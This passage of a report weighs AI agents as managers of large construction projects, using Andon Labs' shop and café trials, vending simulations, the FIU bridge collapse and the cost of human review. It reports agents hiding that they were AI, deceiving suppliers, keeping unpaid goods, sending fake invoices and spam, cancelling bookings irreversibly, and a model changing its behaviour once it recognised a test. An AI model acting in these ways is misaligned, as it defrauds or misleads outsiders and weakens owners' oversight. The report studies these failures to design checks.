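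All of this depends on agents being good at checking designs. The agents that reviewed finished software repairs were far too confident in them, and a plausible drawing could fool a reviewer in the same way. Some problems don't appear in the drawings, such as rock that nobody drilled into. Regulators may also take as long as ever to approve a design, even if it took only two months to produce.

The greater danger may be that owners treat fast design as a reason to start construction early. If an agent can redraw a station in an afternoon, waiting for the final version seems unnecessary, and a sponsor with an opening date to meet will want to begin digging. To get the savings, an owner would have to let the agent change the design freely before construction and make changes difficult once digging starts.

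## What happened when AI agents ran small physical projects

In April 2026 an AI agent called Luna opened a shop in San Francisco. Fitting out a shop is a far smaller job than building a railway, but the manager still has to choose a concept, buy things, hire people and have everything ready on the same day. Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, tests how AI agents behave when they run real operations. Its trials are some of the closest evidence on AI project managers, because Luna and the company's other agents dealt with real suppliers, workers and premises.

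### Opening Andon Market

Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a company credit card. According to SFist (2026), they required only that Luna spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, though they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. When the shop opened, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* describes the founders explaining the instructions and then standing back to watch.

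Luna made the main choices. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which draws on Andon Labs' own post of April 9, describes Luna's work on the concept, prices, stock and hiring, and mentions a muralist for the shop. The stock included books, prints, board games, snacks and clothing. Luna also ordered more candles than the shop needed, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions large unnecessary orders.

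Hiring went fairly well. Luna posted the jobs, interviewed candidates and hired two full-time workers. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so a mistake by Luna could not cost them their wages. The staff do all the physical work. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) describes them greeting customers and restocking shelves while Luna handled inventory, pricing and suppliers.

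On opening day the shop was stocked, but Luna had failed to schedule anyone to work in it. In a schedule network, staffing the first shift is an activity that must finish before the shop can open. Luna had hired the workers and prepared the premises, so a list of finished tasks would have looked good even though Luna had missed the link between those two tasks.

Luna was also not fully open about itself. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that it only told job candidates and suppliers that it was an AI when they pressed it. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said that it owned and operated the shop, although Andon Labs had signed the lease and employed the staff. It also mentioned a board of advisers at Andon Labs who help with certain things. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, separates the decisions Luna makes alone from those it takes to this human "Board". This is the third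 level on the scale of autonomy used earlier, acting with few checkpoints, but Luna could message experienced people.

### The months after opening

Luna predicted that the shop would turn a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU this was unlikely. In a post thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna reported growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a new book club, but also suppliers who had stopped replying and tools that didn't work. Revenue in a shop's second week is bound to look good against its first, and many of the early customers had presumably come to see the AI. Luna acknowledged in the post that novelty brings people in only once.

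The news was worse by September, when an SFGATE reporter visited the store. The headline in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes no customers, nothing useful on sale, and money disappearing fast. One visit can't establish a shop's finances, but this account fits the founders' forecast much better than Luna's.

Luna also had trouble keeping to its own rules. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy but forgot it, and acted only after a reminder. Claudius, an older agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office, had a similar weakness. Anthropic found that it did not reliably learn from its mistakes. For example, it kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that employees could get the same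 drink for free from a fridge beside the machine.

Claudius was also easy to persuade. It gave discount codes to people who asked for them on Slack, and it gave away a tungsten cube. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* later talked a version of the same agent into giving them a PlayStation 5. Contractors on large projects make much of their profit from claims for extra work, so they would probably discover this kind of weakness quickly.

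All these accounts depend heavily on Andon Labs, which benefits from attention because it sells access to Pion, its platform for companies run by AI. But it has published many embarrassing failures, which makes the reports of success easier to believe.

The shop's spending can't be compared with the cost overruns of railways and power stations, because the $100,000 was a limit set by the owner, not an estimate of the cost. Luna could stay under the limit by buying less, which would show some discipline but not an ability to estimate what a job will cost.

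### Eggs in Stockholm

Andon Labs repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm, giving another agent, Mona, a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported brisk trade two weeks after Mona took over.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week's inventory. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes had been spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

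These are functional interface errors. Mona probably had plenty of information about eggs and ovens, but it did not check the order against the equipment in the building. Its first correction failed for the same reason.

The mistakes cost very little because the baristas saw each delivery within days, knew what was wrong with it, and could tell Mona directly. On a railway project, the person who receives the wrong transformer may not discover the problem until commissioning, and may work for a different company from the one that ordered it. The café shows that an agent can make this kind of error often, but its staff also provided quick, free inspection, which large projects rarely have.

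### Bengt hires a worker

Bengt, an office agent at Andon Labs, came closer to construction. Its job was to have a small gym assembled on the office roof. According to Latent Space, the resources Bengt could use included email, money, a phone, a camera and the internet.

Someone had already bought the gym equipment, according to a secondary account by Progkids, so the AI agent Bengt needed only a worker to build the gym. It asked people on Taskrabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, and received eight rejections before finding a man who agreed by the end of the week. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched through a camera as he built the gym, paid him and left a good review.

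Bengt didn't tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching him. When Andon Labs called the worker afterwards, he said he had guessed from the phone call that Bengt was an AI, and he had no complaints. Andon Labs still counted both omissions as mistakes and said it would make sure Bengt disclosed both facts next time. Cameras are useful for checking progress, as the case of the unwelded track suggested, but a construction firm that secretly filmed its workers would end up in a dispute with them.

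The job went well, but it was nearly ideal for an agent. One person did all the work, in one place, with parts a manufacturer had designed to fit together. Bengt paid about ten times the minimum wage, so the trial didn't test whether it could control costs. The trial showed that an agent can hire a stranger to do physical work, and can keep looking after eight refusals.

### A year in business, simulated

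Simulations can run for much longer, and newer models can attempt the same task. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and moves stock. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business. The run ends if the agent can't pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

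In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench 2 table with an average final balance of $15,515. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same generation as the model that opened the shop, averaged $8,018. The best agents kept working at a steady rate all year and found goods at good prices. Their steady work is encouraging for project management, because an agent that lost track of its work over thousands of messages couldn't run anything large. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance, though that figure doesn't come from people taking the test.

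How the agents made money is less encouraging. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments and recorded this as its policy. The instructions told agents they would be "judged solely on your bank account balance", which gave them a very strong incentive to make money. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, while Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5.

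*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, did worse still, coming 12th. The model recognized the test, recalled details from the paper that described it, and suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained. As a result, it bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't earn wholesale prices. This complicates every result of this kind, because an agent that believes it is in a test may be more timid than it would be on a real site, or more honest, and an owner can't tell which from the score.

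### Newer models with real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes what seven models did in 72 hours with $300 each, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it, and then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours.

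Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* used still stronger models in a trial that began on November 30, 2026. Each of three models started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000 of capital, received no human help, could not send unsolicited messages, and had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. The totals below are sums of the results Andon Labs lists for each business.

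| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything because it spent the least. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and came second. An AI project manager that put off difficult purchases would also appear to save money until the work stopped.

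Seventy-seven hours is very little time to build a business, and most people would probably have lost money too, though the trial had no human group for comparison. The trial is better evidence of what the models did than of whether they could eventually have succeeded.

Agents have done better on single jobs with a clear brief. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Yet Fable 5.2 lost money on all five of its businesses. Freelance clients have already decided what they want made, and making that decision is a large part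 of a project manager's job.

### Which failures of large projects appeared

The table sorts these trials by the causes of failure in human-run megaprojects.

| Cause in human projects | In the small trials | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic forecasts | Appeared | Luna's prediction of profit within three months |
| Errors where parts meet | Appeared | A stocked shop with no staff; eggs with no stove |
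| False statements to outsiders | Appeared | Invoices for work not done; deceived suppliers |
| False progress reports to the owner | No clear case | Andon Labs could look at the shop and the accounts |
| Rework under schedule pressure | Hardly appeared | Mistakes seldom spoiled later work |
| Understating cost to win approval | Could not appear | The owner offered the money without asking for bids |
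| Extreme overruns | Could not appear | Budgets limited the losses |

Interface errors are the most telling of these because they appeared even in trials with so few interfaces. A café has perhaps a dozen things that must fit together, and a manager can see all of them from the counter. If an agent overlooks the missing stove, it would be rash to assume that a similar agent will remember the cable between a power supply and a signal cabinet. However, Luna and Mona both started work in spring 2026, and a current model might not make such errors. Opening another café would be a cheap way to test this.

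The absence of rework in these small projects proves very little, because one error couldn't set off others. Surplus candles on a shelf don't hold up the next job the way a misplaced pipe under a concrete floor does. Such chains of errors are a leading explanation for the worst overruns on large projects.

The shop is also weak evidence about whether an agent would stop a failing project. Andon Market was still open in September despite its losses, but Andon Labs runs it to learn how an agent behaves. Closing it would end the experiment, so keeping it open may be sensible.

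### How little a few successes prove

Suppose that an owner lets an agent run several real construction projects and all of them go well. Let p be the chance that any one project turns out badly, and assume that the projects are independent. The chance that n projects in a row go well is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

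(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the 95 percent upper bound. An agent with a failure rate above this bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing a record this good.

After ten clean projects, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 26 percent (30 by the approximation). Getting it below 5 percent takes 59 clean projects, or 60 by the approximation. If one project goes badly, the owner needs 93 projects in total.

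An owner might settle for evidence that the agent manages projects better than people do. If a bad outcome means an overrun of more than 50 percent, the owner can use the shares of projects in Flyvbjerg's database with such overruns to calculate how many projects the agent would need to complete without one.

| Project type | Human-run projects that overran by more than 50% | Clean projects needed to show a lower rate |
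|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 55% | 4 |
| Rail | 27% | 10 |
| Roads | 10% | 29 |
| Solar power | 2% | 149 |

Four clean nuclear plants would be impressive evidence, but agents are unlikely to start there. They are more likely to start with solar farms, where an agent would need about 150 clean projects to show that it does better than people. The 2 percent failure rate for human managers on solar farms is uncertain, because it is based on one failure in 41 projects. Three clean railways would be almost no evidence, because human managers with a 27 percent failure rate would produce three in a row 39 percent of the time.

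Even 60 projects without an overrun are weak evidence of an agent's average cost when overruns have a fat tail. An agent that finished 96 percent of its projects exactly on budget and the other 4 percent at ten times their estimate would have an average overrun of 36 percent, nearly as high as the average for rail projects managed by humans. It would still have a 9 percent chance of completing 60 projects without an overrun, and would then look like a perfect manager to the owner.

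The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If one model runs every project, the projects share its blind spots. A rule from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the damage:

effective number of projects = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two projects. With 60 projects and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of projects is about 9, and the upper bound rises from 5 percent to roughly 30 percent. The rule was designed for averages, not rare failures, so the exact figure is unreliable. If a flaw matters only in a severe flood, for example, 60 projects in dry years provide no evidence about it.

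The record also comes from one particular version of the model, and an upgrade may do worse, as Opus 5.5 did with the vending machine. The record would stay relevant if the owner kept using the old version, but the vendor would have to keep offering it for the ten years it takes to build a railway.

Counting smaller units of work gives a larger sample. An agent could place 3,000 purchase orders in a few months, and if none contained a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.1 percent per order. At that rate, a railway that placed 10,000 orders could still have ten serious errors, which the owner would want to find before construction covered them.

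## Human checkpoints and the decision to stop

An owner who wants to find ten serious errors among a railway's 10,000 orders has to decide where people should look. Large projects rely on stage gates and hold points. At a stage gate, the owner decides whether the project may move to the next stage, for example from design to construction. At a hold point, a crew may not take a certain physical step until a named person has inspected the work. Quality plans also use "witness points", which an inspector may attend, but the work goes ahead if nobody comes.

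The final investment decision is a stage gate. A typical hold point comes just before a crew pours concrete over steel reinforcement, because afterwards nobody can see the steel or move it cheaply. A rough formula shows why the timing matters:

value of a checkpoint = chance of a fault × chance of catching it × (cost of fixing it later − cost of fixing it now)

Suppose the steel in one section of tunnel floor has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and an inspector would catch 70 percent of such faults. Fixing the steel costs $20,000 before the pour and $1 million after it. The inspection is worth about $13,700, so it makes sense even if it delays the crew for a morning at a cost of $5,000. At the same odds, inspecting a partition wall in the site office that costs $20,000 to fix now and $30,000 later would be worth $140.

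A checkpoint is also useless if the reviewer's findings can't change the decision. Tewari (2026) derives a similar result in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*. When an AI agent's plan breaks partway through, measuring the damage is useful only if the result could change whether the agent repairs the plan or replaces it.

### Do gates improve results?

Projects in Sweden's transport program, which Eliasson studied, nearly always pass their checkpoints. Such checkpoints can record an overrun but do little to prevent it.

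The evidence for thorough early planning is somewhat better. Swedish estimates grew much more during planning than after the go-ahead, which suggests that planners can find many of the problems while cancelling is still cheap. But nobody has randomly assigned gates to megaprojects, and owners who plan carefully probably do other things well too, so the records can't show how much a gate improves results.

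### The Florida International University bridge

On March 15, 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami fell onto an eight-lane road, killing six people and injuring ten. The project was far smaller than a megaproject, but investigators documented its checkpoints unusually well. The account below follows the report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019).

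The bridge was a concrete truss with a single row of supports down the middle, so if one connection failed, nothing else could carry the load. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, underestimated the load on a connection near the north end by nearly half and overestimated the connection's strength.

An independent review should have caught this. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices for the review, but the Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) insisted on a separate firm. Louis Berger bid $110,000 for a 10-week review. Two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000, and Louis Berger then agreed to do the work for $61,000 in 7 weeks. The written scope didn't change, but Louis Berger's engineer analyzed only the finished bridge, not the connections or the stages of construction. He later told investigators that the budget and time hadn't allowed for more.

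Louis Berger was not qualified for this type of work. FDOT had rejected the firm's application in 2013 but mistakenly listed it as qualified on the FDOT website, and FIGG didn't ask for the official letter. FDOT also let FIGG submit the 90-percent-complete plans without the reviewer's documents. Louis Berger then certified the final plans, and anyone who saw only the signed certificate would have thought the checkpoint had worked.

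The next warning came on February 24, when workers removing the bridge's temporary supports in the casting yard heard a loud crack. An inspection found damage at the weak connection. On March 10, contractors set the span in place over the road and released the tension in steel rods inside two of the diagonal supports. The cracking then became much worse. Engineers often accept cracks up to about 0.016 inches wide in reinforced concrete, and some of these were more than 40 times that width. The NTSB concluded that the rate of cracking was clear evidence that the structure was heading for failure.

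FIGG told the other firms several times that the cracks were not a safety issue. It proposed retightening the rods in the northern diagonal to return the span to its earlier condition. But cracked concrete doesn't return to its earlier condition. The diagonal met the deck at about 32 degrees, so for every pound of force the rods added to clamp the connection together, they added about 1.6 pounds pushing it towards the end of the deck. FIGG didn't regard the retightening as a design change, so it didn't seek an independent review.

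On March 14, the subcontractor assigned to tighten the rods told the builder, MCM, that the engineer responsible for the design needed to analyze the bridge first. MCM replied that FIGG had already confirmed there was no safety issue. At 9 the next morning, all the main parties met to discuss the cracks while the crew was already setting up. The inspection firm, Bolton, Perez, learned of the tightening only at that meeting, too late to get its specialist inspector to the site. The bridge collapsed at 1:46 p.m., just after the crew had retightened the rods.

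Several of the parties at the meeting had some power to stop the work or close the road.

| Party | Power to act | Why it might not have acted |
|---|---|---|
| FDOT | Full authority over state roads | It had no inspector on site, and FIGG had told it there was no safety issue |
| FIGG's engineer of record | Responsible under Florida rules for engineering decisions that affect public safety | He thought the cracks were harmless |
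| Bolton, Perez | Could close the road together with FDOT and FIU | It could not act entirely on its own |
| FIU | Could suspend the work | It had no professional engineers on its staff |
| MCM | Controlled the site and had arranged lane closures before | It relied on FIGG's assurance |

The reasons in the table are partly inference, but the pattern is fairly clear. Everyone knew about the cracks and relied on the opinion of the firm whose design was in doubt. Each party could also assume that another would speak up, much as in the teams of agents where nobody tested the whole program. ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary on the investigators' recommendations, stresses the importance of defining roles and responsibilities.

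The NTSB recommended a rule that leaves less to judgment. When structural cracks first appear, the responsible parties must immediately close the bridge and the road beneath it, and support the bridge's full weight before anyone returns. An AI agent could have measured the cracks within minutes from photographs the firms already had, but the firms had no crack measurement at which work would automatically stop.

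### When money already spent misleads

Abandoning a whole project is harder than closing a road. One reason is escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. Barry Staw described it in 1976, after an experiment in which people gave more money to a struggling business division if they had chosen that division themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) lists the Sydney Opera House, the Shoreham nuclear plant and Denver's airport among the projects in which researchers have studied it. The usual explanations include sunk costs (money that nobody can recover), the feeling that the end is near, and personal responsibility for the first decision. In a related problem called lock-in, contracts, purchased land and political promises make a project hard to leave even for someone who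 is thinking clearly.

The sensible test ignores past spending. An owner should finish a project only if:

remaining benefit − remaining cost > sale value − cost of cancelling

Suppose the imaginary rail line has already cost $4 billion and needs $4 billion more. If the owner stops now, it can sell land and equipment for $0.5 billion but must pay $0.3 billion to break its contracts.

| $ billion | Ridership forecast holds | Ridership forecast collapses |
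|---|---|---|
| Already spent | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Cost to finish | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Benefit of the finished line | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Result of finishing from here | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| Result of stopping now | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Counting past spending can lead an owner to abandon a project worth finishing or continue one worth stopping. In the first case, the owner should finish the line, even though it will cost $8 billion in total, be worth only $7 billion, and was probably a mistake. In the second case, the $4 billion already spent is not a reason to continue, because finishing would leave the owner $1.2 billion worse off than stopping.

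The test can still fail if the forecast of remaining cost is always too low. Suppose the line is worth $3 billion and the project team says it needs only $2 billion more. The owner agrees, spends the $2 billion, and then hears that the line needs another $2 billion. Finishing looks worthwhile again, and it will each time this happens, much as the tunnel crew stayed at 98 percent complete for months. To guard against this, the owner can check the team's earlier forecasts. If the work so far has cost at least twice what the team forecast, the owner should assume the rest will cost at least $4 billion and stop.

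### Do language models keep failing projects going?

Language models usually avoid the sunk-cost error when asked to make a single decision. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in the open model gpt-oss-120B, whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and whether the project came from a textbook or was newly invented. In people, past spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points.

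Barkett and colleagues repeated Staw's experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini and got the opposite of the human result. The model divided $20 million between two divisions, one of which had received an earlier investment. When that division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the earlier investment itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had.

Prior spending can influence a model even when its final decision doesn't change. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model built for making decisions. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 trials, but mentioning money already spent raised the probability it assigned to investing by about 5 to 9 percentage points, which could change the decision in a closer case. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when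 the question mentioned sunk costs.

The results are less reassuring for agents already partway through a task. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents a research question and a record of ten searches that had led nowhere. They measured how often these agents then switched to the line of search that led to the answer, compared with agents given an equally long record of neutral searches. The record of failed searches made eight of nine models less likely to switch. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, from 87 to 23.5 percent.

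The researchers found that it made no difference whether they told an agent that the earlier work was its own or someone else's. So the agents were probably not defending their own choices, which Staw's subjects seemed to be doing, and may simply have continued in the direction the record suggested. If so, an owner who replaces the agent on a troubled project but hands over all its notes may get the same plan again. It would be safer to give the new agent the goal, the site's current condition and the remaining budget before it sees the old reasoning.

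Agents also persist with tasks they have no means of finishing. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai et al., 2026) tested nine models on tasks that agents could complete, after removing the tools that every successful attempt had used. The models were told to judge whether each task was possible before starting, but they wrongly went ahead in 23.5 to 73.9 percent of cases. Splitting the job between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6 to 17.5 percent, though 54.6 percent matches the result for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the improvement may not apply to all nine.

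Sometimes an agent fails to stop because it is no longer checking current information. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes agents running a simulated company's finances. GPT-5.4 examined the company at the start, relied on increasingly old data for 27 months, and then did nothing until the cash ran out. A Qwen model made repeated forecasts but put off raising money until the company had almost none left.

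A model can also give up too early. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), a model called Centaur abandoned goals more often than the task justified. On a railway project, a manager that did the same would leave tunnels unfinished.

An agent's role and colleagues may matter more than sunk cost. When Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini discuss a failing investment, the pair kept backing it in 46.2 percent of trials when one was in charge and the other advised, and in 99.2 percent when they were equals. The second figure may be unreliable, because the paper gives average allocations of 0.462 and 0.992 for two groups of nearly equal size but 0.487 for both together, which can't be right. In another test, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division an average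 of 69 percent of a $50 million budget. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division, so the choice may have been self-interested. A project owner should still avoid telling an agent that it is "the champion of this railway".

All these tests used invented investments or computer tasks. They suggest that an agent would be less attached to a bad project than the person who launched it, but they don't show that it would recommend stopping one in time. Even if it made that recommendation, the contracts and political promises would remain, and an owner could ignore the agent as SCANA ignored Bechtel.

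### How much review an AI project manager needs

Suppose an AI project manager makes 400 changes a day to designs, orders and schedules, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, so the owner would need 13 reviewers working 8-hour days. If each reviewer can concentrate for only 6 of those hours, the owner would need 17.

Finding reviewers who understand tunnels, signals and contracts well enough is harder than paying them. Thirteen reviewers at $200,000 a year each would cost $26 million over ten years, about half a percent of a $5 billion railway. Even a small shortage of reviewers would soon cause delay. Twelve could check 384 changes a day, 16 fewer than would arrive. After 50 working days, the queue would reach 800 changes, and each new one would wait two days for a reviewer. With only five reviewers, the owner would have to accept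 a growing queue or reviews of 6 minutes each.

Samsami argues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* that a plan for human oversight should include auditable figures for how much the AI produces and how much reviewers can check. The paper gives no worked example, but it explains why the words "human review" are not enough. Four decades of research on automation bias show that people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, particularly when checking takes effort. An owner could measure this by planting known errors among the AI's changes, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before they reach the site. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the owner can estimate that the review catches roughly 60% of similar errors.

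Professional rules already restrict how far an owner can reduce review. The paper by Samsami describes these:

- The model law of the US council of engineering licensing boards says that an engineer in "responsible charge" must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and be able to answer questions about the decisions.
- Federal rules for bridge inspections require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and to take an active part throughout.
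- The American Society of Civil Engineers holds that AI can't replace the judgment of a licensed engineer.
- The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has required its members to keep registers of AI risks since March 2026.

An engineer who approved all 400 changes alone would have 72 seconds for each and could hardly answer questions about them. The US rules don't ban the software, but they leave that engineer at legal risk.

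The EU's AI Act treats software that allocates workers or scores their performance as high-risk, but not software that judges the condition of a bridge. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main obligations for the worker-management systems to December 2027. Samsami also considers an agent that forecasts cost and schedule, and finds that none of the laws reviewed places any obligation on it. An owner would rely on such an agent when deciding whether to abandon a project.

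Signatures also have limits, because they establish who is accountable for a decision without ensuring that it is right. Florida's rule on responsible charge applied to the FIU bridge, and the engineer who held that responsibility approved tightening the rods.

### What the remedies cost

An owner can review some of the 400 changes more closely than others. Suppose 20 of them each day lead to something expensive to undo, such as a concrete pour or a large order. Reviewing each of those for an hour takes 20 hours. Checking a random tenth of the other 380, at 15 minutes each, takes 9.5 hours, so four people could do all of it. The sample would miss most isolated errors, but if the agent made the same mistake in 20 of the 380 changes, the sample would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one.

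Tests of agents support putting checkpoints before irreversible steps. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one they should carry out and one they should refuse or ask about. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half. Some agents took an action they couldn't reverse and only then noticed the reason not to. One agent, told to move a traveler to a later flight, cancelled the original booking before checking for a suitable seat. A construction agent could make the same mistake by cancelling one supplier before another had agreed to deliver.

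The agent shouldn't decide which of its own changes are irreversible. If it made 20 irreversible changes a day and wrongly labeled 1 in 20 as routine, an average of one a day would escape review. It is safer to require human review before every concrete pour, demolition, burial of pipes or order above a set price. A checkpoint tied to a date is easier to put in a contract, but the work may already be irreversible by then.

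| Remedy | What supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints before irreversible steps | Agents that cancelled first and checked afterwards | Crews wait for an inspector |
| Independent estimates and inspection | The missed design errors at FIU | Higher fees and a longer design stage |
| Reviewers told to look for faults | Adversarial review of software repairs | More false alarms, at about twice the price per review |
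| Authority to stop outside the project | The open road under the FIU bridge | Some unnecessary stops |
| Modular design | Lower overruns on modular projects | Parts that fit the site less exactly |

Independent review costs little compared with what it protects, but it only works if the reviewer has time to do it. At FIU, cutting the reviewer's fee saved $49,000. FIGG, the designer, also chose the firm that would check its design, and a firm that wants more work from a designer has some reason to be agreeable. The owner or the regulator should choose the reviewer and set the fee. On a project run by AI, this would mean the team managing the agent doesn't pick the people or software that check it.

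Adding another AI adviser may not help. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) reports that when a second model advised working agents on whether to continue, change course or give up, costs rose but success did not. A second model is more useful as a reviewer told to look for faults, though that instruction made one model more doubtful of good repairs as well as bad ones.

The authority to stop work should belong to someone who doesn't lose money or standing when it stops. That could be a public inspector for a dangerous physical step, or a lender or auditor for the whole project. The owner could agree to thresholds for stopping the project when it makes the final investment decision, before it has spent much. One threshold might be a remaining cost above $4 billion, as estimated by someone outside the project.

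Outsiders will sometimes stop work that was safe. About 60,000 vehicles a day used the road near the FIU bridge. If a closure had delayed each of them by 15 minutes, and a driver's time is worth $20 an hour, a week-long false alarm would have cost about $2 million, which is small compared with six lives. Closures over every hairline crack would be harder to defend, so the trigger should refer to structural cracks.

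Modular design reduces the damage from errors that escape every check. Tewari calculated how many steps of a plan someone must recheck, on average, when one step fails. The average is 20.5 for a single chain of 40 steps, 5.5 for four separate chains of 10, and 1 for 40 independent steps. The calculation doesn't use construction data, but it is consistent with modular projects having fewer extreme overruns. However, a standard station may waste space on an awkward site, and a flaw in a standard part will appear wherever crews install it.

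Delay is a serious argument against adding many checkpoints. If 60 approvals lie on the critical path and each takes two working days, they add 120 working days, or 24 weeks. If the owner has already borrowed $5 billion at 5 percent, the interest over that time is about $115 million, more than four times the ten-year cost of the 13 reviewers. Delay also tempts people to bypass the checks. At FIU, FDOT waived the documents for one review, and MCM ordered the final tightening as a "rushed request".

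Adding reviewers can also make each review less careful, because every reviewer expects the next to be careful. An owner should therefore prefer a few checkpoints with enough staff to answer within hours. The owner could also record how often each checkpoint changes anything and drop those that never do, except where a missed fault could kill someone, since a long clean record doesn't rule out a rare fault.
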